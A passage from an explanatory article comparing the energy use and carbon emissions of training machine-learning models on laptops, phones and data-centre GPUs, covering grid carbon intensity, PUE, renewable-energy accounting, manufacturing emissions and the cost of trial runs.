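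Xue and colleagues also trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was too large for any one laptop or phone. They estimate energy use of 152 Wh for the GPU, 27 Wh for four laptops working together and 98 Wh for 15 phones. The laptop and phone figures include an allowance for sending data over Wi-Fi, based on an assumed connection speed and radio power. If the GPU again drew 220 watts, it still ran at only about 2.6 trillion FLOP/s, so this test probably has the same weakness as the first.

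The A5000 is also a workstation card, so the test doesn't show how energy-efficient a large data centre is. Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B give some idea of this. Training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or about 340 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. At 1,460 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server and the building, this is about 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

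| Training run | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, with overheads | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| OPT-125m on the laptop, at 15 W | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| OPT-125m on the laptop, if it drew 60 W | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| OPT-125m on the phone | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| OPT-125m on the A5000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

By this measure, a well-run data centre is about three times as efficient as the laptop if we use the laptop's best figure, and eleven times if we use the more cautious one. But a small project that rents one GPU is unlikely to match Meta's efficiency, because engineers had tuned that run to keep thousands of chips busy. A beginner's program may be no more efficient than what Xue and colleagues ran on their A5000.

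### Training spread over users' phones

Google reached nearly the opposite conclusion about phones. It studied federated learning, which *Green Federated Learning* (2023) defines as many devices, such as smartphones, training a model together on data that stays on each device. A server sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it briefly on its own data, and the server combines the changes the phones send back. Companies use the method mainly for privacy.

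Google's researchers compared the energy needed to process 10 million training examples on a TPU in a data centre and on phones. The model was a small network with about 10,000 parameters that guesses what kind of place a phone is in, such as a local business. They ran it on the TPU and estimated the energy for phones from records of Google's federated learning system. The TPU and its server used about 47 kJ in the comparison (the study also gives 59 kJ as the average of three runs). The phones and their supporting systems used about 567 kJ, or 12 times as much.

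An average phone holds 16 examples and goes through them ten times, so 10 million examples require 62,500 phone sessions. The estimate for all of them breaks down as follows:

| Part of the process | Energy per session | Energy for all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on the phone | 2.2 J | 138 kJ |
| Keeping the phone awake | 0.5 J | 31 kJ |
| Wi-Fi on the phone | 0.27 J | 17 kJ |
| Broadband | 0.1 J | 6 kJ |
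| Google's coordinating server | 6 J | 375 kJ |

Computing on the phones accounts for about a quarter of the total energy, and the coordinating server uses two-thirds. Google's researchers warn that the server figure is an average over all their models and is probably too high for a model this small. But they also left out most of the energy that keeps home internet equipment running, and including a share of it would raise the total to about 2,300 kJ.

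The data-centre side was inefficient too. The TPU was busy less than 1% of the time because the program could not supply data fast enough, and the server's CPUs used 86% of the 47 kJ. Google's researchers expect tuning to reduce this energy use significantly, which would make the phones even less efficient by comparison.

### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study measured how much energy the same work would need on chips that are kept busy. Google's example requires very little arithmetic. By the rule of six, a network with 10,000 parameters needs 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process 10 million examples. At 10¹¹ operations per joule, that would take six joules, compared with 47,000 on the TPU server and 567,000 on the phones. Nearly all the energy in both cases went on keeping equipment running, moving data and coordinating the work.

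A session on each phone involves about 10 million operations, which the phone in Xue and colleagues' test could perform in less than a thousandth of a second. Google allows five seconds per session in its figures, including waiting. The calculations for OPT-125m took the same type of chip almost an hour, so starting up and waiting mattered much less.

Each study also compared phones with an underused accelerator, so both overstate the energy that efficient data-centre training needs. Correcting for this would weaken Xue and colleagues' case for phones and strengthen Google's case against them.

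Federated learning can be less wasteful with larger models. Google's system for Gboard, its phone keyboard, uses about 92 joules per session, including servers, and 43% of that is computation on the phone. The 150,000 sessions in a day use about 3.8 kWh in total. This is little energy for a product with so many users, but it does not show whether a data centre could do the same training with less energy.

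Google's result has little bearing on training a model on a single laptop, where there is no coordinating server, there are no phones to wake up, and the data is already on the machine. Xue and colleagues' single-laptop test is a closer match, though there are doubts about the 15-watt figure and the GPU's low speed.

### Chargers and the 25-fold claim

Google's researchers identify a second disadvantage of phones, the energy their chargers use. A typical phone uses 9.3 Wh a day, but they estimate that its chargers use another 19.8 Wh, for a total of 3.1 times the phone's own use. They measured ten chargers with a plug-in meter and relied on a survey that suggested about 2.7 chargers per phone. The average wireless charger drew 0.36 watts with no phone on it, ten times as much as a wired charger, and 2.5 watts while holding a fully charged phone.

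They treat the factor of 3.1 as a phone's equivalent of PUE and compare it with 1.1 for a cloud data centre. But most of the charger energy does not depend on how much the phone computes. A spare charger left in a socket draws the same power whether or not the phone trains a model. Training adds only to the energy lost while the battery charges, which is about 3.6 Wh a day for Google's mix of chargers, according to its own figures. The factor for extra use is therefore about 1.4, or about 1.15 with an efficient wired charger.

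Google's researchers then multiply the charger penalty by a difference in electricity supply, using 0.475 kg of CO2e per kWh for phones worldwide and 0.074 for a Google data centre in Oklahoma. Choosing a clean location is one of the practices that Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google, recommend for cutting training emissions. The study concludes that training on phones can cause up to about 25 times the emissions even if the computation uses the same energy. The inputs it states give less than that:

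(3.1 ÷ 1.1) × (0.475 ÷ 0.074) ≈ 18

With the charger factor of 1.4, the result is about 8. Most of it comes from comparing an average electricity supply with an unusually clean one.

The study multiplies the factor of 25 by the 12-fold difference in energy, which would make emissions 300 times as high, although it summarises this more cautiously as two orders of magnitude. Multiplying the two overestimates emissions, because Google's own servers use two-thirds of the energy in the phone case, and they need no phone chargers and could run in the same clean data centre. Applying each factor only to the equipment it concerns gives emissions about 80 times as high with the full charger penalty, or 40 times with the smaller one.

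A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. When users' phones train a tiny model in very short sessions, they emit much more carbon than a data centre would. But the amounts are small. Even the higher estimate is about 85 g of CO2e for the 10 million examples, less than driving a quarter of a mile in the EPA's average car. Google makes phones and sells data-centre computing, so it has a commercial interest in both, but it published enough detail for others to check the calculation.

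### Choosing a machine

The best way to choose between two machines is to run the same short piece of training on both. After a few minutes' warm-up, the developer reads the power from a meter at the wall, multiplies it by the time per example, and tries two or three batch sizes on each machine. Where testing isn't practical, the evidence supports a rough rule:

| Job | Machine likely to use the least energy |
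|---|---|
| Decision trees, or a shallow network with fewer than about a million parameters | A computer that is already on, usually with its CPU |
| An image, sound or language model that fits in a laptop's memory | The GPU of a recent, efficient laptop, or a desktop GPU that the job keeps busy |
| A model too large for one laptop, or a run that would take it weeks | Data-centre GPUs with large batches and well-tuned software |
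| A small model that learns from data on many phones | A server, if privacy allows the data to leave the phones |

The second row is the least certain because it rests on a few short tests and the ranking can change with the software. An old laptop without a usable GPU does not belong in that row. In Sierra-Herrera and colleagues' image test, the gaming laptop's CPU used eight times as much energy as the desktop GPU.

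For a short job, choosing between a laptop and a GPU makes little difference. A laptop that draws 50 watts for an hour uses 0.05 kWh, so even a machine ten times as efficient could save only 0.045 kWh, or about 20 g of CO2 at the world-average carbon intensity. If the same laptop ran day and night for a month, it would use 36 kWh, and moving the job to a GPU that is kept busy could save most of that.

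## Electricity supply, cooling and the manufacture of the machine

A laptop can use less energy than a data centre for the same training job and still cause more emissions, if coal supplies the laptop's electricity and rivers or reactors supply the data centre's. Leaving manufacture aside for the moment, training at home emits less only if:

home energy × home carbon intensity < cloud energy × PUE × cloud carbon intensity

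Home energy is the electricity measured by a meter at the wall. Cloud energy is the electricity the servers use, before multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) to include cooling and the building's other overheads.

### The same job on three grids

Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives an average of 21.3 g of CO2e per kWh for Sweden, where nearly all electricity comes from hydropower, nuclear plants and wind. It gives 335.4 g for Germany, which gets 28% of its electricity from wind and 20% from coal, and 676.6 g for Poland, which gets half of its electricity from coal. These averages cover the electricity used in each country, including imports.

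Germany represents an average grid here, although its electricity produces about a quarter less CO2e than the world average. Down To Earth's *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal* reports that the think tank Ember calculated a world average of 458 g of CO2e for 2025.

The table shows a job that uses 10 kWh on either machine, so only the grid and the PUE differ. Google's average PUE is 1.09, and the average in a worldwide survey of data centres is 1.52.

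| Grid | At home | Data centre, PUE 1.09 | Data centre, PUE 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.21 kg | 0.23 kg | 0.32 kg |
| Germany | 3.4 kg | 3.7 kg | 5.1 kg |
| Poland | 6.8 kg | 7.4 kg | 10.3 kg |

If the home machine and the server are in the same country, their electricity has the same carbon intensity, and training at home emits slightly less carbon, provided the home machine is as efficient as the server. If they are in different countries, the difference in carbon intensity between the two grids usually determines which emits less. Training at home in Poland emits about 21 times as much carbon as training in a Swedish data centre with an average PUE.

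Rearranging the inequality shows how efficient the home machine would have to be:

home energy ÷ cloud energy < PUE × cloud carbon intensity ÷ home carbon intensity

For a home in Poland and a Swedish data centre with a PUE of 1.14, the right-hand side is 0.036, so the home machine would have to do the job with less than 4% of the server's energy to emit less carbon. For a home in Sweden and a data centre in Poland, the home machine could use 36 times as much energy as the server and emit the same amount of carbon.

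Even in the most favourable result for laptops, a laptop in Poland would emit more than a GPU in Sweden. The language-model run would take 2.4 kWh on Xue and colleagues' laptop and 18.7 kWh on their GPU, but it would emit 1.6 kg on the laptop in Poland and only about 0.45 kg on the GPU in Sweden, including cooling.

Carbon intensity varies most of the three factors, and is 32 times as high in Poland as in Sweden. Machine efficiency comes next. By the earlier estimates, a well-run data centre does three to eleven times as much computation per kWh as a laptop, though a poorly used GPU can do much less. PUE matters least, because the survey average is only 1.4 times Google's figure.

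### Cooling in data centres and at home

The survey average, from Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), gives every site equal weight, so a small old server room affects it as much as a huge new data center. When the institute weighted sites by size, the average fell to 1.36. It also reports that new large sites routinely achieve 1.3 or lower. A rented GPU is likely to be in a larger site.

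Cloud companies report lower figures still. Amazon's *Year in Review* gives 1.14 for its data centres in 2025, against an average of 1.25 for public clouds and 1.63 for data centres that businesses run on their own premises. A university's own server room may therefore have a higher figure than either a cloud or a home. Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon's cloud division funded, explains part of the difference. A company that designs both the servers and the building can choose machines that tolerate warmer air and match the cooling to them, whereas one that rents space to many customers has to cool whatever they install.

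Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 and "83% less overhead energy than the industry average". The 83% applies only to overhead, which is 0.09 kWh per kWh of computing at Google, compared with 0.54 in the previous year's industry survey. Google's total energy for the same computing is 29% lower. Eliminating the remaining overhead would cut that total by only another 8%.

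A home computer has no cooling plant. Its charger or power supply wastes some electricity, as a server's does, so the comparison should count this loss for both.

Air conditioning can eliminate the home machine's small advantage. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat in the room. If an air conditioner moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity, removing the heat from a 10 kWh job takes another 3.3 kWh. That is equivalent to a PUE of 1.33, which is worse than Amazon's or Google's.

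In winter, the computer's heat can replace some of the room's heating. In a room with a plain electric heater and a thermostat, 10 kWh of heat from the computer replaces 10 kWh from the heater, so the training adds almost nothing to the electricity bill or to emissions. If the room has a heat pump, the saving is only about a third of the job's energy, because the pump would have used that much electricity to supply the same heat. If the computer's heat replaces heat from a gas boiler, it avoids roughly 0.2 kg of CO2 per kWh. A 10 kWh job in Germany then causes net emissions of about 1.4 kg instead of 3.4 kg, and in Sweden the same job lowers total emissions. These savings are lost if the heating runs regardless of the room's temperature or if the user opens a window.

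### Choosing a region or an hour

Cloud customers can choose where their jobs run. Google Cloud's *Use regions that consume low-carbon energy* advises them to look for regions labelled "Low CO2" and to schedule flexible jobs for the hours when the local grid is cleanest. An older Google Cloud table lists carbon intensities of 112 g per kWh in Finland and 738 g in Warsaw. A user can select Finland in a few seconds, unless the law or a contract requires the data to stay in another country.

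People who train models at home can't change their grid, but they can train when its electricity is cleanest. In Germany, average carbon intensity in 2025 ranged from 239 g per kWh in the cleanest hour of the day to 387 g in the dirtiest, so moving a job between those hours could cut its emissions by up to 38%. In summer, when solar panels supply much of the midday electricity, the range was 155 to 376 g. The Polish range was narrower in proportion, from 550 to 744 g.

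| Grid | Cleanest hour of 2025 | Yearly average | Dirtiest hour of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 12 g | 21 g | 58 g |
| Germany | 97 g | 335 g | 633 g |
| Poland | 318 g | 677 g | 941 g |

Sweden's dirtiest hour of the year was cleaner than Germany's cleanest, so moving a job from Germany to Sweden would cut emissions more than rescheduling it to any hour in Germany. Waiting for the right day helps more than waiting for the right hour. Germany averaged 111 g on its cleanest day and 560 g on its dirtiest, a fivefold difference. An artist with no deadline could wait for windy or sunny weather, and a long run that can be paused could be spread over several such days.

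In Germany, low electricity prices nearly always coincided with low carbon intensity (the correlation was −0.89), so someone on an hourly tariff who trains when electricity is cheap will usually be using low-carbon electricity. In Sweden, price and carbon intensity were almost unrelated.

These comparisons use averages, which can exaggerate the benefit of moving a job. Sweden is a large exporter of electricity and sent 7.3 billion kWh to Poland in 2025, according to the Swedish report. If a new job in Sweden uses electricity that would otherwise have gone to Poland, a Polish coal plant may have to make up the difference. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) also warns that data centres that use a lot of energy in northern Sweden could worsen shortages in the south. The same reasoning strengthens the case for running jobs when there is surplus wind or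 solar power. Germany had 576 hours of negative prices in 2025, when producers had to pay to get rid of electricity, and a job run in one of those hours may use power that would otherwise have been wasted.

### What "100% renewable" means

Large cloud companies often describe their electricity as 100% renewable, which would make the right-hand side of the inequality close to zero. Companies calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where the company's buildings are. The market-based method takes account of the company's purchases, mainly contracts and certificates that let it count some renewable generation as its own.

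Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh in a day, half of it at night, and its owner buys certificates for 100 MWh from a solar farm. The market-based emissions total is zero, but the location-based total includes emissions from the grid electricity that ran the servers at night.

The two methods can give very different figures for the same company, as they do for Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet reported that it procured 100% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* found nothing in the company's figures that needed material correction. It lists Alphabet's emissions from purchased energy under both methods, shown here in millions of tonnes of CO2e.

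| Region | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| World | 15.15 | 2.82 |

Alphabet's location-based emissions in North America are 15 times its market-based emissions, about half the ratio between the Polish and Swedish grids. Dividing Alphabet's worldwide emissions by its energy use gives roughly 340 g per kWh with the location-based method, similar to the German grid, and 64 g with the market-based method.

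Alphabet's market-based emissions are above zero despite its 100% renewable electricity figure because the two are calculated under different rules. Alphabet calculates the percentage by dividing its renewable electricity for the year by its total use worldwide, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. Certificates reduce market-based emissions only in the market where the company uses the electricity, and clean power is hard to buy in parts of Asia. S&P Global (2026) reports that only 13% of the electricity for Google's data centres in Asia-Pacific was carbon-free by the company's own, stricter measure, and attributes this to a shortage of land for solar and wind farms.

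Market-based accounting has some justification, because long contracts can secure bank finance for wind farms that would not otherwise be built. Google signed contracts for more than 12 GW of clean energy in 2025. Buying a certificate from a fifty-year-old dam has much less effect on what gets built. The method can also count the same electricity twice. In Europe, suppliers can use a "residual mix", which is the grid average after removing the renewable power that other customers have claimed. According to Ernst & Young's report, no such figure is available elsewhere, so a home user in Arizona may be counting the same solar power as a nearby data centre.

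Matching certificates to electricity use hour by hour would bring the two methods closer together, because a solar certificate would no longer cover electricity used at night. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, Google began using certificates in 2025 that show the hour of generation, in line with a proposed change to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most companies follow.

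The location-based figure is fairer for comparing a home with a data centre, because most people know only their local grid average for the home. Anyone who uses the market-based figure for the data centre should also use it for the home, and a household on a renewable tariff would then also count as having nearly zero emissions from electricity.

The choice of method also explains some contradictory news reports. S&P Global reports that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025, while Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's emissions reached a record. The 2% fall is a market-based figure that covers only Google's own operations, while the record total includes its suppliers.

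Grid averages may also become less accurate for data centres. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an IEA projection that about half of data centres' electricity will come from gas and coal in the near term, partly because the centres run day and night and cannot easily shift their work to windy or sunny hours. For a site with its own gas-fired power plant, the right figure is that plant's carbon intensity, even if the surrounding grid is cleaner.

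### Dividing up the emissions from manufacture

Alphabet reported 8.98 million tonnes of emissions from equipment and buildings, including a small amount from customers' use of the devices it sells. This is its largest category of emissions after location-based electricity. It is 59% of the location-based electricity figure but more than three times the market-based one, so a company that claims clean electricity has most of its remaining footprint in manufacturing.

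The usual way to assign part of a machine's embodied emissions to one job is:

job's share = manufacturing emissions × hours used ÷ lifetime hours

Apple (2026) estimates the lifetime emissions of the MacBook Neo, a small laptop, at 103 kg of CO2e, assuming it lasts four years. The total includes transport and the electricity its owner uses, so it slightly overstates the emissions from manufacture. However, it is Apple's own estimate and may depend on suppliers' purchases of clean power. In Apple's *MacBook Pro 16-inch Product Environmental Report* (2024), suppliers' low-carbon electricity reduces the total for that larger laptop by more than 15%.

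The lifetime hours in the formula can mean hours of use or hours on the calendar, and the choice matters a great deal. For the ten-hour training run from the first worked example, the shares are:

| How lifetime hours are counted | Lifetime hours | Share of manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours of use a day | 2,920 | 0.35 kg |
| Eight hours of use a day | 11,680 | 0.09 kg |
| Every hour for four years | 35,040 | 0.03 kg |

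The electricity for the same run emits 0.23 kg at Ember's world average, 0.34 kg in Poland and 0.01 kg in Sweden. In Sweden, manufacture accounts for most of the run's emissions by any of these counts. Spreading manufacturing emissions over hours of use makes more sense for a laptop, because it does no useful work while closed. This method also gives a rarely used machine a high footprint per hour.

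Morand and colleagues' life-cycle method gives a comparable figure for a data-centre GPU. Their estimate of 3,300 tonnes for making GPT-4's hardware works out at about 58 g per GPU-hour for an A100 and its share of the server. They assumed a three-year life with the server in use half the time, which gives about 760 kg per GPU, more than seven times the laptop's total. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) found that one in three operators typically replace servers every three years, so that lifespan is realistic for many servers.

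The GPU has much higher manufacturing emissions than the laptop, but it spreads them over far more work. At the speed Meta's H100s reached when training Llama 3.1 405B, the laptop's ten-hour job would take 32 seconds. At 58 g per hour, the job's share of the GPU's manufacturing emissions would be about half a gram, against 90 g for a laptop used eight hours a day. An H100 may have higher manufacturing emissions than an A100, but not by enough to close that gap. Poor utilisation can close most of the gap, because a small network that ran at only a hundredth of that speed would occupy the GPU for 53 minutes, and its share would be about 50 g.

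### Machines that people already own

Advocates of home training can argue that the emissions from making their laptops should not count, because they bought the machines for other uses and those emissions have already happened. Xue and colleagues make this argument for phones and laptops in general. They reason that the emissions from making a personal device "would always be incurred", so only the extra electricity should count when its spare computing capacity is used.

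Training a model on a computer someone already owns causes no additional manufacturing emissions if the owner did not choose a more powerful machine with training in mind, the training does not wear it out sooner, and nobody else would have used it instead. A student who buys a laptop with a better GPU to train models causes the difference in manufacturing emissions between that laptop and the one they would otherwise have bought, even if they also use it to write essays.

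Wearing out a laptop early can easily add more emissions than the electricity used for training. Long training runs keep a laptop hot, which damages its battery, and a failing battery is a common reason to replace the whole machine. If heavy use shortened the MacBook Neo's life from four years to three, it would waste a quarter of the 103 kg of emissions from making it, or about 26 kg. At the world average for electricity, that equals the emissions from about 1,100 hours of training at 50 watts. It is uncertain how much training shortens a laptop's life in practice, and an occasional ten-hour run probably makes no difference.

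The argument that an existing laptop's manufacture should not count also applies to the GPUs in a data centre. They already exist too, and one customer's short job will not cause a company to order another. Leaving out the laptop's manufacture while including the GPU's compares the additional emissions from one with the average emissions from the other. However, cloud companies buy hardware in response to total demand, so many small jobs together do lead to new GPUs, whereas people mostly buy laptops for other reasons. This justifies giving the laptop's manufacture less weight than the GPU's, but not leaving out the laptop's entirely while counting the GPU's in full.

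Keeping an old machine reduces emissions most when the alternative is buying a new one. Apple's report for the Mac Studio, a powerful desktop, gives total emissions of 276 kg. Suppose someone who trains image models on the CPU of an old gaming laptop is considering a new desktop. The laptop's CPU used 23.6 kJ per epoch in Sierra-Herrera and colleagues' test. If the desktop needed only 1.6 kJ, as the MacBook's GPU did, it would cut energy use by 93%. At the world average carbon intensity and the old laptop's 85 watts, the saving would offset the 276 kg after an amount of training that would take the laptop about 7,600 hours, or more than ten months without a break. At Sweden's carbon intensity, the amount needed would take the laptop nearly 19 years.

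Few artists train that much, so buying an efficient computer to cut training emissions usually increases total emissions. Renting a GPU for the occasional long job avoids both the purchase and the old laptop's inefficiency. Xue and colleagues mention a proposal to build computing clusters from discarded phones, which would extend the life of hardware that has no other use. They prefer phones still in use, because newer devices are more efficient and better at training.

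### An H100 against 15 laptops or 69 phones

Xue and colleagues estimate that one H100 causes about 7 tonnes of CO2e over three years, including its manufacture, assuming the average carbon intensity of the European and North American grids. They calculate that matching its computing capacity would take 15 laptops or 69 phones, each training for an extra eight hours a day while it charges. The H100's emissions would be four times those of the laptops and eight times those of the phones, counting only the added electricity for the laptops and phones. These ratios fall to 3.5 and 6 when Wi-Fi traffic during the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model is included.

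With a fourfold reduction, the 15 laptops emit about 1.75 tonnes, or 117 kg each. The table changes one assumption at a time and uses the manufacturing estimates above.

| Assumption | H100 | Laptops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, electricity only for laptops | 7.0 t | 1.75 t | 4 times lower with laptops |
| Laptops last two years instead of four | 7.0 t | 2.9 t | 2.4 times lower |
| Machines bought for the purpose, 103 kg each | 7.0 t | 2.3 t | 3.1 times lower |
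| Machines bought for the purpose, 276 kg each | 7.0 t | 3.1 t | 2.2 times lower |
| The H100 exists anyway but would be switched off | 6.2 t | 1.75 t | 3.6 times lower |
| The H100 exists anyway and another customer uses it | 0 | 1.75 t | Laptops add 1.75 t |

The rows for purchased machines are based on only five machines, because a computer bought for training can run 24 hours a day instead of eight, so buying them makes less difference than one might expect. The last row matters most because, while demand for GPUs exceeds supply, moving a job to laptops probably lets someone else's job run sooner, and the data centre's emissions hardly change.

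A larger problem is that Xue and colleagues count too few laptops. They say that they need 15 with Apple's M2 Pro chip, and they quote speeds of 267 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 53 trillion for the laptop chip. The H100 is therefore about five times as fast, and the laptops work only a third of the day, which gives 15. But 53 trillion is the speed of the M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. The M2 Pro has at most 19 GPU cores, a quarter of the Ultra's maximum of 76, so about 60 laptops would be needed. At 117 kg each, they would emit 7 tonnes, as much as the H100.

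Other choices in the comparison favour the data centre. An H100 running at 700 watts for three years uses 18,400 kWh, which would emit 6.2 tonnes at Germany's carbon intensity, so the 7-tonne estimate seems to cover only the GPU. Including the rest of the server and the cooling would roughly double the estimate, and 60 laptops would then emit about half as much as the H100.

However, the comparison uses theoretical speeds for both chips, and the laptops probably fall much further short of theirs. Meta's H100s sustained about 340 trillion operations per second in training, more than the 267 trillion in the comparison, while Xue and colleagues' own laptop managed about 1.3 trillion when it trained OPT-125m. At those speeds, it would take about 800 laptops to replace one H100, and they would emit around 90 tonnes. These figures overstate the laptops' disadvantage, because a short test of a small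 model is unlikely to show their best speed and Meta's engineers had tuned their software carefully. The count of 69 phones also relies on a theoretical speed, more than 60 times what the researchers' phone achieved.

The fourfold and eightfold reductions depend mainly on how much computation each machine does per kWh. The comparison uses figures from specifications rather than measured training runs, so the reductions are unreliable even if we accept counting only the electricity used by owned devices.

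## Trial runs and models that were trained before

The comparisons so far cover a single training run, but most projects involve more than one. Developers test their programs, compare settings, abandon failed runs and repeat successful ones. Many small projects also start from a model that someone else has trained. The extra runs and the use of an already trained model can each change a project's footprint more than the choice of machine does.

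### How cheap runs add up

Researchers use some runs for debugging, because a first attempt often crashes or trains on the wrong data. They use others to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the batch size and the number of epochs. They then repeat the best setup with different random starting values, called seeds, to check that a good result wasn't luck. They may also run ablation studies, which remove one part of a design at a time to see whether it matters. *Green Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests that some researchers rerun failed experiments because writing checks to prevent the errors would take them longer.

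If the runs are similar, the total is:

project energy = energy per run × number of runs

The ten-hour laptop run used 0.5 kWh. Repeating it 200 times takes 100 kWh and emits about 45 kg of CO2 at the world-average carbon intensity. By the earlier estimate, training Kim and colleagues' model with 1.4 billion parameters took 37 kWh, so by the 75th run the laptop project has used more energy than that single larger run. A fair comparison would also count the larger model's trial runs.

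In *EURO-5K* (2026), researchers trained models to find reporting obligations in about 5,200 sentences of EU law. They fine-tuned versions of BERT with 110 million parameters, testing 50 combinations of settings for each version and training every combination with five seeds. The five runs with the final settings took about 0.07 kWh in total. If the other combinations took about as much, the search for each version used about 3.5 kWh. That is roughly 17 times the energy used to fine-tune a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters once with standard settings, which took about 0.2 kWh. The best small and large models were about equally accurate.

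A project with a small dataset and a gaming GPU can still use a fair amount of electricity. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) tested whether artificial images could make up for a shortage of retinal scans. It roughly estimates that training the image generators emitted 36 kg of CO2e and that four sets of experiments emitted 90 kg, which together equal about 570 of the ten-hour laptop runs. The researchers measured one experiment with CodeCarbon and assumed that the others emitted carbon at the same rate.

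### Development emissions in larger projects

Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the trial runs behind OLMo, a series of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025). The models had 20 million to 13 billion parameters. For each run, the researchers logged the GPUs' power on one server more than once a second and scaled the result up to all the servers. They left out the power used by each server's other components, so their totals are too low.

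Development took 813 runs, which used 459 MWh and emitted 159 tonnes of CO2e. Final training used 913 MWh and emitted 312 tonnes, and making the hardware added 22 tonnes. Development emitted about half as much as final training and accounted for 32% of total emissions. The 375 trial runs for models with 7 billion parameters used 196 MWh, more than the 157 MWh for the final training of OLMo 2 7B, although these trials served several models.

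For the next generation, Olmo 3, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that development took 82% of GPU-hours, excluding those spent generating artificial training data. It compares this with about 50% in the earlier study, but that study's figures give 41%, so the increase was larger than the comparison suggests. Olmo 3 had more training stages, each with its own settings to test. Development emitted 2,757 of the project's 4,251 tonnes.

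The most detailed record comes from Moshi, a speech model that Kyutai, a French AI lab, developed over nine months. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs and totals for the language model Moshi was built on. Final training took less than 4% of the computation, while design and tuning took 71%, ablation studies and safety analyses 11%, failed runs 10% and debugging 3.9%.

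| Project | Share for final training | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Noor (2022) | 65% | Emissions, including flights and data storage |
| OLMo (2025) | 63% | Emissions, including hardware |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 18% | GPU-hours |
| Moshi (2026) | under 4% | GPU-hours |

The figures vary partly because the studies counted different things and partly because newer methods take more trial runs. Final training took 15.5% of the computation for Moshi's fairly standard language model but only 0.9% for its more novel tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens. An artist who follows a published method should need fewer trials than one who invents a new one.

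In these projects, none of which resembles a hobbyist's, total computation was between about 1.5 and more than 25 times that of final training. A multiplier of 25 would raise the laptop run's emissions from 0.22 kg to 5.5 kg, about as much as an average car emits in 14 miles, by EPA figures. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* asks researchers to document every experimental run, and a small project can do this by leaving a power meter connected from the first test.

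### Stopping early and testing on a sample

*Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems* (2026) describes early stopping, in which a program regularly tests the model on examples kept out of training and ends the run when the results stop improving. Suppose a developer plans 100 epochs and sets the program to stop after ten without improvement. If the best result comes at epoch 40, training ends at epoch 50 and uses half the planned energy, and the developer keeps the version saved at epoch 40. The tests also use energy. They took 10% of the computation in Moshi's development, so López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest testing less often and on fewer examples.

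Energy use depends heavily on the length of training. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026) measured the energy used to train language models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on three types of GPU. Training ten times as long in each round used six to eight times as much energy. The length of training explained 85 to 91% of the variation in energy on each type of GPU, while model size explained less than 10%.

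Cancelling bad runs early limits the computation they use. In Kyutai's logs for Moshi, failed runs made up 42% of training runs but only 10% of the computation, mostly because researchers cancelled them quickly. The average failed run used roughly a sixth as much computation as the average for other runs.

Developers can also make each trial smaller. Verdecchia and colleagues used up to 92% less energy when they trained their spam filter on fewer messages. In Morrison and colleagues' project, the average trial of a 7-billion-parameter model used 0.52 MWh, about a three-hundredth of the energy used to train OLMo 2 7B in full, so it must have processed far less text. If a developer tests 50 settings on a tenth of the data and then compares the best three on all of it, the tests use as much energy as eight full runs instead of 50. But the best settings for a sample may not suit the full dataset.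 In particular, the right number of epochs often depends on the amount of data.

Another method, successive halving, starts many trials and repeatedly drops the worse half. With 16 settings, the developer trains all of them for one epoch, then continues the best eight to epoch 2, the best four to epoch 4, the best two to epoch 8 and the last one to epoch 16. This takes 48 epochs, whereas training every setting for 16 epochs takes 256. Successive halving can discard a setting that starts slowly but would have finished best.

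Running too few trials can also waste energy. Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *The Power of Training* that badly chosen settings used up to five times as much energy to reach the same accuracy on the same machine. If a search uses 60 kWh and finds settings that cut each run from 5 kWh to 1 kWh, the next 15 runs will save as much energy as the search used. Someone who will train only one model is better off copying published settings for a similar task.

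### What fine-tuning changes, and how much energy it takes

Fine-tuning is probably the most common form of small-data training. A few hundred pictures can be enough to teach an existing image generator a style because it can already generate images. Training a new generator from scratch on the same pictures would give a far worse result.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. The most popular alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions called adapters. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers, or matrices. As *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) explains, LoRA replaces an original matrix W₀ with:

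W = W₀ + B × A

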